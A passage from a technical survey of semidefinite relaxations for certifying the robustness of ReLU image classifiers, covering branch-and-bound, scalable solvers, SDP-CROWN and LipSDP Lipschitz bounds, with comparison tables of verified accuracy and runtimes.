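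A follow-up paper, *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026), used a low-rank solver to test wider and deeper random networks. The 2018 relaxation loosened as the networks grew, while the doubly non-negative one matched the exact answer in all but two instances. The solver found the best doubly non-negative bound in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. However, proving that a solution is optimal still required solving another full-size semidefinite program, and without that proof the solver's answer is not a valid certificate. These networks had two inputs and a few neurons per layer, and neither paper reports verified accuracy on a trained classifier. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on trained networks.

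### Branch-and-bound on a semidefinite program

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), return to the missing inequality $s\le t^2$ and show that one direction per neuron is enough. The quadratic part of a neuron's ReLU equation is $h^2-h\,(w^\top x)$, where $w$ holds its weights. As a matrix, this expression has a single negative eigenvalue,

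$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\sqrt{1+\|w\|^2}\Bigr),$$

so it equals a positive multiple of one square minus a positive multiple of another, $t^2$. For a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the subtracted direction is $t\approx0.92x+0.38h$.

Suppose the entry $s$ for this $t$ equals $t^2$. The semidefinite condition can only overestimate the other square, so the true value of $h(h-z)$ is at most zero, the value the relaxation assigns to it. The linear constraints make $h$ and $h-z$ non-negative, so their product is zero and the neuron behaves like a real ReLU. If this holds for every neuron, the whole relaxation is exact.

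The verifier computes a range $[l,u]$ for each $t$ and adds the straight-line limit $s\le(l+u)t-lu$. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks the neuron where the gap between $s$ and $t^2$ contributes the most error and splits its range of $t$ in the middle. With a range from $-1$ to $2$, the line is up to $2.25$ above the parabola $s=t^2$. After the split, each half has its own line, which is at most about $0.56$ above the parabola. The verifier solves a separate semidefinite program for each half, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's method has to combine the pieces into one inequality. With enough splits, the bound approaches the exact worst-case margin.

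The table compares the methods on the first 100 test images. Each cell gives verified accuracy and the average time per image. PGD-NN, LP-NN and Grad-NN are the three networks from 2018, and the other rows give the number and width of the hidden layers.

| Network | PGD upper bound | Linear program | β-CROWN | 2018 SDP | Layered SDP | With RLT cuts | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
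| PGD-NN | 94% | 7%, 2 s | 88%, 8 s | 82%, 12,079 s | 91%, 2,036 s | 94%, 3,622 s | 92%, 2,161 s |
| LP-NN | 80% | 78%, 0.5 s | 80%, 0.1 s | 80%, 50,733 s | 80%, 260 s | 80%, 159 s | 80%, 284 s |
| Grad-NN | 84% | 6%, 7 s | 76%, 65 s | 80%, 43,156 s | 84%, 6,643 s | 84%, 11,141 s | 84%, 6,800 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 91% | 0%, 2.8 s | 78%, 238 s | 52%, 6,760 s | 75%, 1,034 s | 90%, 3,297 s | 80%, 1,379 s |
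| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 86% | 1%, 4.4 s | 69%, 461 s | 22%, 2,148 s | 35%, 446 s | 70%, 10,800 s | 47%, 625 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 96% | 3%, 6.3 s | 84%, 190 s | 76%, 25,850 s | 92%, 3,180 s | not tested | 93%, 3,875 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 20 | 20% | 0%, 0.3 s | 17%, 0.3 s | 16%, 7,804 s | 17%, 3,663 s | not tested | 18%, 5,315 s |

The RLT column comes from the 2022 paper and the others from the 2023 one, so the times are only roughly comparable. The RLT times are also for runs with interval ranges, while the accuracies are for symbolic ranges. For the network with eight hidden layers, the papers list different perturbation sizes, $0.015$ and $0.026$, but the same PGD upper bound and layered SDP result, so one of the sizes is probably a misprint. The linear program's results depend heavily on the set-up. On PGD-NN, the 2022 paper lists 65% instead of 7%.

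Branch-and-bound raised the layered SDP's certification rate by 12 percentage points on the network with eight hidden layers, by 5 on the network with five layers of 100 neurons, and by at most 1 on the rest. The 2023 paper leaves RLT cuts out of its comparison, although they certified 23 and 10 points more than branch-and-bound on the first two networks, respectively. Branch-and-bound certified less in practice, even though it can close the relaxation gap completely and RLT cuts can only narrow it, because closing the gap requires solving many computationally demanding semidefinite programs.

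Whether the semidefinite programs certify more images than β-CROWN, the linear method that splits neurons into on and off cases, depends on the network. On PGD-NN, Grad-NN and the network with five layers of 200 neurons, even the layered SDP certified three to eight percentage points more than β-CROWN. On the network with eight hidden layers, β-CROWN certified almost twice as many images as the layered SDP in about the same time. Adding RLT cuts put the SDP only one point ahead of β-CROWN and took over 20 times as long. β-CROWN ran on a GPU and the semidefinite programs on a CPU, so part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware and the solver.

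## Making semidefinite programs cheaper to solve, from 2020

Semidefinite programs took minutes or hours per image, partly because researchers ran them on general-purpose solvers that were not designed for neural networks. From 2020, several groups developed solvers and reformulations that exploit a network's structure.

### Where the cost comes from

Most general solvers use an interior-point method, which starts from a matrix $P$ whose eigenvalues are all positive and moves towards the optimum while keeping them positive. If the network has $n$ values, counting its inputs, $P$ has about $n^2$ entries, and the matrix operations in each step take time of order $n^3$. At each step, the method must also solve a system of equations with one unknown per constraint. In the worst case, the number of constraints also grows like $n^2$, and the solver then needs memory of order $n^4$ and time of order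 $n^6$, according to Dathathri and colleagues.

The solver's working memory is a bigger problem than storing the matrix, which takes up about 8 megabytes for 1,000 values and 800 megabytes for 10,000. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that the solver needs about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons, and the same rule gives a terabyte for 1,000 neurons. That estimate is too pessimistic for small networks, since Batten and colleagues solved programs of about that size on a computer with 32 gigabytes. The 2018 relaxation has only a few constraints per neuron, well below the worst case.

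Running time is the tighter limit. The 2018 program took about 25 minutes per image for a network with about 1,000 values. A network ten times as large would take 17 days per image if the time grew in proportion to $n^3$, and 48 years if it grew in proportion to $n^6$. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, consider a matrix with 986 rows, enough for an MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons, already near the limit of MOSEK, a leading commercial solver. Batten and colleagues ran MOSEK on a matrix with more than twice as many rows, but it took over five hours per image.

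Each program also covers only one rival class, so an image from a dataset with a hundred classes normally needs 99 of them.

### Why solvers fail on deep networks

An interior-point solver needs a strictly feasible program, meaning one that allows at least one matrix with only positive eigenvalues. If a program and its dual are both strictly feasible, their optimal values are equal, and the solver can stop when the gap between its current values for the two programs closes. Otherwise the gap may never close, and rounding errors can lead to wrong answers.

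Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that semidefinite relaxations of deep networks tend to lose strict feasibility. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on images shrunk to $5\times5$ pixels. For each problem, they computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix could be, using 512-bit arithmetic to keep rounding errors small. On MNIST, this value averaged about $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers and $3.5\times10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten layers, it was zero to within numerical error. The solver finished only 18% of the problems with ten layers and none with sixteen.

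The range limits on neurons help to explain this. Suppose a neuron's value $x$ has a proven range from $l$ to $u$, with midpoint $m$. The relaxation's range constraint is then equivalent to

$$P[x^2]-2m\,P[x]+m^2\;\le\;\Bigl(\frac{u-l}{2}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is $w^\top Pw$ for a vector $w$ of length at least 1, so the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ cannot exceed the right-hand side. If a neuron's value can vary by only 0.001, the smallest eigenvalue is at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$. One such neuron is enough to make the smallest eigenvalue this small, and a deeper network has more neurons that could be nearly constant.

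In the extreme case, a neuron is always off and both its limits are zero, which makes the smallest eigenvalue exactly zero. Verifiers usually remove such neurons first, but they cannot find all of them with fast bounds. Ueda and colleagues blame the ones that remain, but their proof covers only neurons whose upper limit in the program is zero, and they had already removed all of those. They also proved that a neuron with very small weights and offset forces the smallest eigenvalue close to zero.

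They tried five remedies on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, this time with full-size images and ordinary precision. The two best were allowing a small error in each ReLU equation and removing the range limits on hidden neurons. The table shows the share of problems solved, where "solved" means only that the gap between the program and its dual closed to within $10^{-6}$.

| Layers | 2018 relaxation | Layered SDP | Error of 0.01 allowed in ReLU equations | No range limits on hidden neurons |
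|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three remedies were to rescale the matrix, to rescale the weights, and to replace the ReLU with a looser function. None of them solved more than 8% of the problems at ten layers. Across all depths, the existing methods failed on 41% of the problems, and the remedies solved 88% of those.

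Ueda and colleagues conclude that range limits on hidden neurons do more harm than good, because removing them barely changed the bound. But they measured this only on problems that every method solved, which leaves out nearly all the deep networks. Their conclusion also conflicts with the 2018 experiments, in which the relaxation certified fewer than 10% of images without these limits. Removing the limits may let the solver finish but leave a bound too loose to certify anything.

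### How any set of multipliers gives a proof

A verifier does not need the solver to finish, because any valid multipliers prove some lower bound on the margin. The two-neuron example shows what such a proof looks like. Its margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$, with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and both inputs between $-1$ and $1$. Writing $p=h_1+h_2$, every allowed input satisfies

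$$\begin{aligned}
2.5-p\;=\;\tfrac{3}{35}&+0.85\,(1-x_1^2)+0.35\,(1-x_2^2)+0.35\,(x_2-h_1+h_2)^2\\
&+0.85\,\bigl(x_1-\tfrac{7}{17}\,p\bigr)^2+\tfrac{7}{34}\,\bigl(p-\tfrac{17}{7}\bigr)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Expanding the right-hand side and using the ReLU equations $h_1^2=h_1(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2^2=h_2(x_1-x_2)$ confirms this. No term after the first can be negative, so the margin is at least $\tfrac{3}{35}\approx0.0857$. The multipliers are $0.85$ and $0.35$ for the limits on the inputs and $0.7$ for the ReLU equations. The optimal values are about $0.854$, $0.354$ and $0.707$, but the bound is only $0.0001$ below the relaxation's optimum.

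In general, a verifier subtracts a candidate bound and the multiplied constraints from the margin, which leaves $v^\top Sv$, where $v$ contains a 1 and all the values in the network. If $S$ has no negative eigenvalue, this expression is a sum of squares, which proves the candidate bound. If the smallest eigenvalue is $-\gamma$, the expression is at least $-\gamma\|v\|^2$. The limits on the network's values give a maximum for $\|v\|^2$, so the verifier can lower the candidate bound by $\gamma$ times that maximum to get a proved bound.

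### First-order steps on a GPU

Dathathri and colleagues work only with the multipliers and never build the matrix $P$. They rescale the network's $N$ values to lie between $-1$ and $1$. For multipliers $\mu$, let $c(\mu)$ be the constant part of the remaining expression and let $M(\mu)$ hold its other coefficients. With the sign converted to the margin, their bound is

$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;c(\mu)-\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i+\tfrac12\,(N+1)\,\min\bigl(0,\;\lambda_{\min}\bigl(M(\mu)+\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)\bigr)\bigr),$$

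where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and the numbers $\kappa_i$ are extra multipliers. Increasing $\kappa$ can remove negative eigenvalues but also lowers the bound through the second term. Raghunathan and colleagues trained their first certificate with a bound of the same form. The only restriction on the multipliers is that none may be negative.

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

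1. Find the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors.
2. Use this eigenvector to compute the direction in which the bound rises fastest, and move the multipliers that way.
3. Set any negative multipliers to zero.

Multiplying the matrix by a vector takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network, which GPUs do quickly. The method never needs to store the matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On a large convolutional network, a round with Lanczos took 0.2 seconds, while an exact eigenvalue calculation took five minutes. Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so an unfinished run could make the bound too high. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use the exact calculation for the final certificate.

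They tested convolutional networks that had not been trained with verification in mind, using the first 500 test images. Each instance took up to about three hours on a GPU, though most took less.

| Network and perturbation | PGD upper bound | Semidefinite bound | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 neurons, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 neurons, $\epsilon=2/255$ | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
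| CIFAR-10, 20,000 neurons, $\epsilon=2/255$ | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The larger CIFAR-10 network withstands more attacks than the smaller one, but the verifier certifies fewer of its images. The same eigenvalue error reduces the margin more in a larger network, because the formula multiplies it by $N+1$. An eigenvalue of $-0.0001$ lowers the margin by 0.05 with 1,000 values and by 0.5 with 10,000.

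Dathathri and colleagues also used the method to verify a generative model, one of the applications that had motivated their work. The model was an MNIST digit decoder with about 10,000 neurons, and they verified that the squared distance between the decoded image and the original stayed within a limit. A semidefinite program can handle this quantity directly, whereas a linear program would first have to relax it. The method verified the property for perturbations about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

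On networks with about 1,000 neurons, the method took up to 15 minutes, and its bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver. But Batten and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. In their tests, it certified 84% of images on PGD-NN, compared with the 91% that Dathathri and colleagues had reported, and none on four deeper networks before reaching its iteration limit. Ueda and colleagues expect a loss of strict feasibility to affect first-order methods even more than interior-point methods, but they did not test this. If it did, the bound would be loose but still valid, because it holds for any multipliers.

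### One matrix for each pair of layers

Batten and colleagues kept the general solver and split its matrix. A ReLU equation multiplies a neuron's output only by itself and by outputs of the previous layer. No constraint in the relaxation therefore uses products between layers that are further apart. The single matrix can give way to several smaller ones, each built from a 1 and two adjacent layers:

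$$P_k=v_kv_k^\top,\qquad v_k=\bigl(1,\;x^{(k)},\;x^{(k+1)}\bigr).$$

Each layer between the first and the last appears in two of these matrices, and extra equations require the entries they share to agree.

This split does not loosen the bound. If each layer is a point and a line joins any two layers that share a constraint, the result is a chain. A chain is a simple chordal graph, which is a graph where every loop of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbors on the loop. By a known theorem, when the pattern is chordal, positive semidefinite blocks that agree where they overlap can always be completed to one large positive semidefinite matrix. The solver can therefore leave out the entries outside the blocks. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) notes that zeros in the weight matrices could provide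 further savings, which matters for convolutional networks.

The split saves the most in deep networks. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, it replaces a matrix of 2,385 rows with one of 985 rows and seven of 401. If the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, this reduces it nearly tenfold. Batten and colleagues measured a similar drop, from 19,698 seconds per image to 1,874, but the split was not the only cause. The equations between blocks add some work, and they also saved work by removing neurons that were always off, which does not change the optimum once the program includes the triangles' upper lines.

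Removing neurons can save even more time than splitting the matrix. On LP-NN, the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the time fell from 2,453 seconds to 12. This network has only one hidden layer, so there are no pairs of layers to separate, and the gain probably comes largely from removing neurons that are always off. Both methods took over 20 times as long on this network in the later comparison described in the previous section, but the ratio of their times was almost the same.

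Two blocks that share a layer of 200 neurons have about 20,000 entries in common, and each shared entry adds an equation. Batten and colleagues tried a faster version that requires only the neuron values to agree between blocks, not their products. On a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons, the time fell from 2,133 seconds to 89, but verified accuracy fell from 92% to 33%, barely above the linear program's 30%. Most of the semidefinite bound's advantage on this network therefore comes from requiring the products to agree between blocks.

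### Searching over low-rank matrices

Chiu and Zhang reduce the number of variables differently, by factoring the matrix. A positive semidefinite matrix $P$ of rank $r$ can be written as $P=UU^\top$, where $U$ has $r$ columns. In the vector picture of the relaxation, each row of $U$ is the vector for one value, and $r$ is the number of dimensions the vectors span. The best solution for the two-neuron example needed only the directions $\vec e$ and $\vec x_2$, so its rank is two. For a matrix with 986 rows, a factor of rank 10 has 9,860 entries, while $P$ has about 486,000 distinct ones.

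Searching over $U$ makes $P$ positive semidefinite automatically, but the problem is no longer convex, and the search may stop at a local minimum. The margin found there is only an upper bound on the relaxation's minimum, so it does not certify robustness.

The proof comes from the multipliers that a standard nonlinear solver returns along with its answer. Chiu and Zhang use them to build the matrix $S$ and obtain the bound

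$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;z_0+R^2\,\min\bigl(0,\;\lambda_{\min}(S)\bigr),$$

where $z_0$ is the candidate bound and $R^2$ is an upper limit on the sum of the diagonal entries of $P$. It holds wherever the search has stopped. If the search has found the global minimum and $U$ has enough columns, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound equals the margin found, provided that a mild technical condition holds. The condition fails, for instance, when a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero.

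When an eigenvalue is negative, Chiu and Zhang add a column to $U$ and move along the corresponding eigenvector, which lowers the margin and escapes the local minimum. In their experiments, at most ten columns were enough to reduce the gap to $10^{-8}$, but guaranteeing this in every case can take on the order of $\sqrt n$ columns. Zhang's rank-two solver from 2020 had no such procedure and could verify a global minimum only when the relaxation was exact.

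The experiments used $\ell_2$ balls of radius $\rho$ and MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, taken from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images were certified, and the average time per image on a laptop. The low-rank method ran with and without pre-activation bounds, and α,β-CROWN had a 300-second limit.

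| Training and radius | PGD upper bound | Low-rank, with bounds | Low-rank, without bounds | α,β-CROWN | Best triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\rho=1.0$ | 774 | 762, 47 s | 757, 28 s | 672, 24 s | 209, 8 s |
| PGD, $\rho=1.5$ | 471 | 411, 56 s | 392, 20 s | 248, 138 s | 11, 11 s |
| Normal, $\rho=0.3$ | 916 | 911, 128 s | 866, 21 s | 797, 23 s | 728, 8 s |
| Normal, $\rho=0.7$ | 485 | 381, 156 s | 187, 30 s | 124, 253 s | 37, 19 s |

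On the PGD-trained network at $\rho=1.0$, the low-rank method certified all but 12 of the images that survived the attack. The $\ell_2$ ball gives it an advantage because bound propagation is especially loose there. In the last row, the method certified about half as many images without pre-activation bounds, which is evidence against the advice to drop range limits.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea in 2026 to the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is tighter because it also forbids negative entries in $P$. The search time grew roughly in proportion to network size, while an interior-point solver's time grew with the cube of network size. Proving that a solution is a global minimum is harder, however, because the extra constraints allow many different sets of multipliers for the same solution. The set that the nonlinear solver returns may not provide a proof even when the solution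 is a global minimum. They therefore solve a full-size semidefinite program to find the valid set that makes the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible, which uses up much of the time that the factorisation saves.

### One program for all rival classes

None of these methods avoids solving a separate program for every rival class. Boyer and colleagues combine them into one by adding a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival $j$ and minimising

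$$f(x)_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\beta_j\,f(x)_j\qquad\text{with}\quad\beta_j\in\{0,1\},\quad\sum_{j\ne i}\beta_j=1 .$$

Exactly one $\beta_j$ equals 1, and the minimum is reached when that $\beta_j$ belongs to the most dangerous rival, so the exact problem has the same answer as the smallest of the separate problems. The semidefinite relaxation puts the $\beta_j$ into the last block of the matrix and allows them to be fractions, so it can mix several rivals. Boyer and colleagues add inequalities to limit this mixing. They also leave out any rival whose score is always below another rival's.

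Their second saving is to remove neurons that are always on. Such a neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so its formula can replace it everywhere. This creates a difficulty for the layered matrices. Suppose $a=2x+1$ is always on and feeds a neuron with output $h$ in the next layer. The ReLU equation for $h$ contains the product $ha$, which becomes $2hx+h$. Since $x$ and $h$ are two layers apart, no block contains $hx$. Boyer and colleagues bound it instead. If $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, for example, then $h\ge0$ implies

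$$l\,h\;\le\;hx\;\le\;u\,h .$$

These inequalities keep the blocks small but loosen the relaxation. When stable active neurons sufficiently outnumbered unstable ones, removing them cut the solving time by 40% to 60% or more, depending on the method.

The table compares the new program with the layered SDP and with the version to which Lan and colleagues added RLT cuts. Both of these earlier methods solve one program per rival. The 9×200 and 9×100 networks are retrained versions of standard MNIST benchmarks, named for their number of layers and neurons per layer. Each cell gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the average time per image for all rivals together.

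| Network | One program for all rivals | Separate programs with RLT cuts | Separate layered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9×200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | one image, 92,776 s | one image, 72,136 s |

On 9×200, the combined program certified 15 more images than the version with RLT cuts in less than half the time. On 9×100, it certified 16 fewer and took longer. The combined program probably did better on 9×200 partly because it used more cuts. It used 60% of the possible RLT cuts, while the separate programs used 10% because each cut has to be added to all nine. On 9×100, the combined program used every possible cut and still did worse. Boyer and colleagues found that removing active neurons particularly reduced its certification rate on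 this network.

With ten classes, the plain layered programs are harder for the combined program to beat than the version with RLT cuts. They certified as many images as that version on both MNIST networks and were over five times as fast as the combined program on 9×200. With a hundred classes, the combined program is much faster, because the total time for separate programs grows in proportion to the number of classes. The layered programs took 20 hours for the single CIFAR-100 image tested, while the combined program took 35 minutes on average. Its time also stayed almost constant in a test with 5 to 67 classes. The CIFAR-100 result is still modest, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and $\epsilon$ was only $0.001$.

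### The remaining size limit

According to Chiu and colleagues, direct semidefinite verification is still limited to about 10,000 neurons, even with the first-order and low-rank solvers and a GPU. Dathathri and colleagues finished their calculations on the CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 neurons, but certified only about half as many images as survived the PGD attack. In their preliminary tests, this gap grew further on larger networks.

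## Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation, 2025–2026

In 2025 Chiu and colleagues introduced SDP-CROWN, which can handle networks too large for direct semidefinite solvers. It runs ordinary bound propagation but takes the constant term of each layer's linear bound from a small semidefinite program. The dual of that program has a simple formula, so the verifier needs no solver. The method is meant for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

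### Why bound propagation is loose on a ball

The last step of bound propagation minimises a linear function over the input set, and this step is exact when the set is a ball. The error comes from an earlier step, when the verifier chooses the lines that replace the ReLUs. It chooses them using only each neuron's range, so they must hold for every combination of values in the box formed by those ranges. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of this box are $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

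For example, let $x$ be any vector of length at most 1 with $n$ entries, and minimise

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\dots-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_n).$$

Each entry ranges from $-1$ to $1$, so the upper line of its triangle is $\tfrac12x_i+\tfrac12$. Replacing every ReLU by its upper line gives

$$-\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)\;\ge\;-\tfrac12\sum_ix_i-\tfrac n2 .$$

The entries of a vector in the ball add up to at most $\sqrt n$, so for $n=100$ the bound is $-5-50=-55$. The true minimum is $-10$, attained when every entry is $0.1$. Each upper line touches its ReLU only at $x_i=-1$ and $x_i=1$, and at most one entry of a vector in the ball can equal $-1$ or $1$.

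### Keeping the slope and recomputing the offset

Suppose bound propagation has reached a layer whose outputs have coefficients $c$, and has found a linear lower bound $g^\top x+h$ on $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope $g$ and recomputes the offset $h$. The best offset for a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat x$ is

$$\min_{\|x-\hat x\|_2\le\rho}\;c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x .$$

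This problem is not convex, so Chiu and colleagues relax it. They write each $x_i$ as $u_i-v_i$, where $u_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $v_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, so that $u_iv_i=0$. For each neuron, a $3\times3$ positive semidefinite matrix represents the pairwise products of 1, $u_i$ and $v_i$. Only the ball constraint, which limits a sum over all neurons, links them. In the dual, this constraint has a single multiplier $\lambda$, and once $\lambda$ is fixed the problem splits into one problem per neuron.

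A short calculation leads to the same formula. Inside the ball, $\tfrac\lambda2(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2-\rho^2)$ is never positive for $\lambda>0$, so adding it to the objective can only lower the minimum. After adding it, drop the ball constraint and minimise over each $x_i$ separately. Let $s_i=g_i+\lambda\hat x_i$. Apart from a constant, neuron $i$ contributes

$$\begin{aligned}
&(c_i-s_i)\,u_i+\tfrac\lambda2u_i^2 &&\text{if } x_i=u_i\ge0,\\
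&s_i\,v_i+\tfrac\lambda2v_i^2 &&\text{if } x_i=-v_i\le0 .
\end{aligned}$$

If the first coefficient $a$ in either line is negative, the minimum of that line is $-a^2/(2\lambda)$, and otherwise it is 0. Taking the lower of the two lines for every neuron gives the paper's main theorem. For every $g$ and every $\lambda>0$, the bound $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge g^\top x+h(g,\lambda)$ holds throughout the ball, with

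$$h(g,\lambda)=-\tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda\bigl(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|_2^2\bigr)+\tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\Bigr),\qquad \phi_i=\min\{c_i-s_i,\;s_i,\;0\}.$$

The verifier raises the bound by adjusting $\lambda$ together with the slopes that α-CROWN already optimises. This adds one parameter per layer, compared with about $n^2$ for a direct semidefinite program on a layer of $n$ neurons.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best choice is $\lambda=\|\phi\|_2/\rho$, which gives

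$$h=-\rho\,\bigl\|\min\{c-g,\,g,\,0\}\bigr\|_2 .$$

Chiu and colleagues proved that no larger offset is valid for the same slope. Ordinary bound propagation has the offset $-\rho\,\|\min\{g,0\}\|_1$, which uses the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries instead of its Euclidean length. In the example with 100 ReLUs, every entry of $g$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the sum is 50 and the length is 5. The new bound is $-5-5=-10$, which is exact.

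In this example, the offset improved by a factor of $\sqrt n=10$ and the whole bound by a factor of 5.5. For a centred ball, $\sqrt n$ is the largest possible improvement in the offset, and it occurs only when all $n$ entries of $\min\{g,0\}$ are equal. If only one entry is nonzero, the two offsets are the same. For balls with other centres, the evidence for a gain is experimental.

### From balls to Lipschitz certificates

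In later layers, the formula needs a ball that contains all the pre-activations. SDP-CROWN gets its radius from the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. If the input moves by at most $\rho$, the pre-activations of layer $k$ therefore move by at most

$$\rho\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2\,\|W^{(2)}\|_2\cdots\|W^{(k)}\|_2 .$$

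In the two-neuron example, the pre-activations are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. If the inputs lie in the unit ball, the pre-activations lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt2$, because the weight matrix stretches every vector by $\sqrt2$. Bound propagation gives the lower bound $2.5-x_1-\sqrt2$, which is at least $0.086$. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope but reduces the subtracted constant from $\sqrt2$ to 1, which raises the bound to $0.5$, the exact minimum.

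Chiu and colleagues work through an example with two hidden layers in which the bound improves from $-2$ to $-\sqrt2$. The network computes $-|x_1-x_2|$ on a ball of radius 1 around $(1,1)$, where the minimum is $-\sqrt2$, so this bound is exact too.

Multiplying the norms all the way to the output gives a certificate without any bound propagation. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

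$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|x-y\|_2\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y .$$

The margin is the difference between two scores, so it can fall by at most $\sqrt2\,L\rho$ when the input moves by $\rho$. An image is therefore safe if its clean margin over every rival is larger than $\sqrt2\,L\rho$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derive this test in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. An upper bound on $L$ also works, and the product of the spectral norms is the easiest to compute. A verifier can also apply the argument directly to the margin by replacing the last matrix with the true class's output weights minus the rival's. In the two-neuron example this gives $2.5-\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=0.5$, which is again the exact answer.

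The product is usually much too large for deeper networks because it uses the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a perturbation, even though the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer hardly stretches.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues use a semidefinite program, LipSDP, to find a smaller upper bound on $L$. Compare two runs of a network with one hidden layer. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs, $\Delta z=W^{(1)}\Delta x$ the difference between the pre-activations, and $\Delta h$ the difference between the hidden outputs. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so each $\Delta h_r$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z_r$, and

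$$\Delta h_r\,(\Delta z_r-\Delta h_r)\;\ge\;0 .$$

LipSDP looks for the smallest $L$ for which some non-negative multipliers $\lambda_r$ satisfy

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|W^{(2)}\Delta h\|_2^2-2\sum_r\lambda_r\,\Delta h_r(\Delta z_r-\Delta h_r)\;\ge\;0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including pairs that no network produces. For real pairs the sum is not negative, so the inequality implies that the output changes by at most $L\|\Delta x\|_2$. The left-hand side is a quadratic function of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. Requiring it never to be negative means requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite, and the matrix is linear in $L^2$ and the multipliers.

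This program doesn't depend on any clean image, so it can be solved once for the whole test set. The drawback, as with Raghunathan and colleagues' gradient certificate, is that the constant must also hold for inputs far from any real image.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. The last was supposed to be the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that it is invalid. It assumes that the slope inequality also holds for the difference between two neurons' changes. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The inputs change by $1.5$ and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The differences are $0.5$ for the inputs and $-1$ for the outputs, and

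$$-1\cdot(0.5+1)\;=\;-1.5\;<\;0 .$$

Pauli and colleagues also built a small network that approximates the cosine function and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. For this network, the faulty version accepts arbitrarily small values of $L$. The other two versions are valid.

The version with one multiplier per neuron took 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into groups of layers, bound each group separately and multiply the bounds. This method also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the plain product.

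Later methods require less computation. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis* describes ECLipsE, whose bounds are almost as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP, which turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described LipSDP and its variants as much less scalable than multiplying norms. The algorithms listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) for computing the Lipschitz constant exactly take exponential time.

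### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

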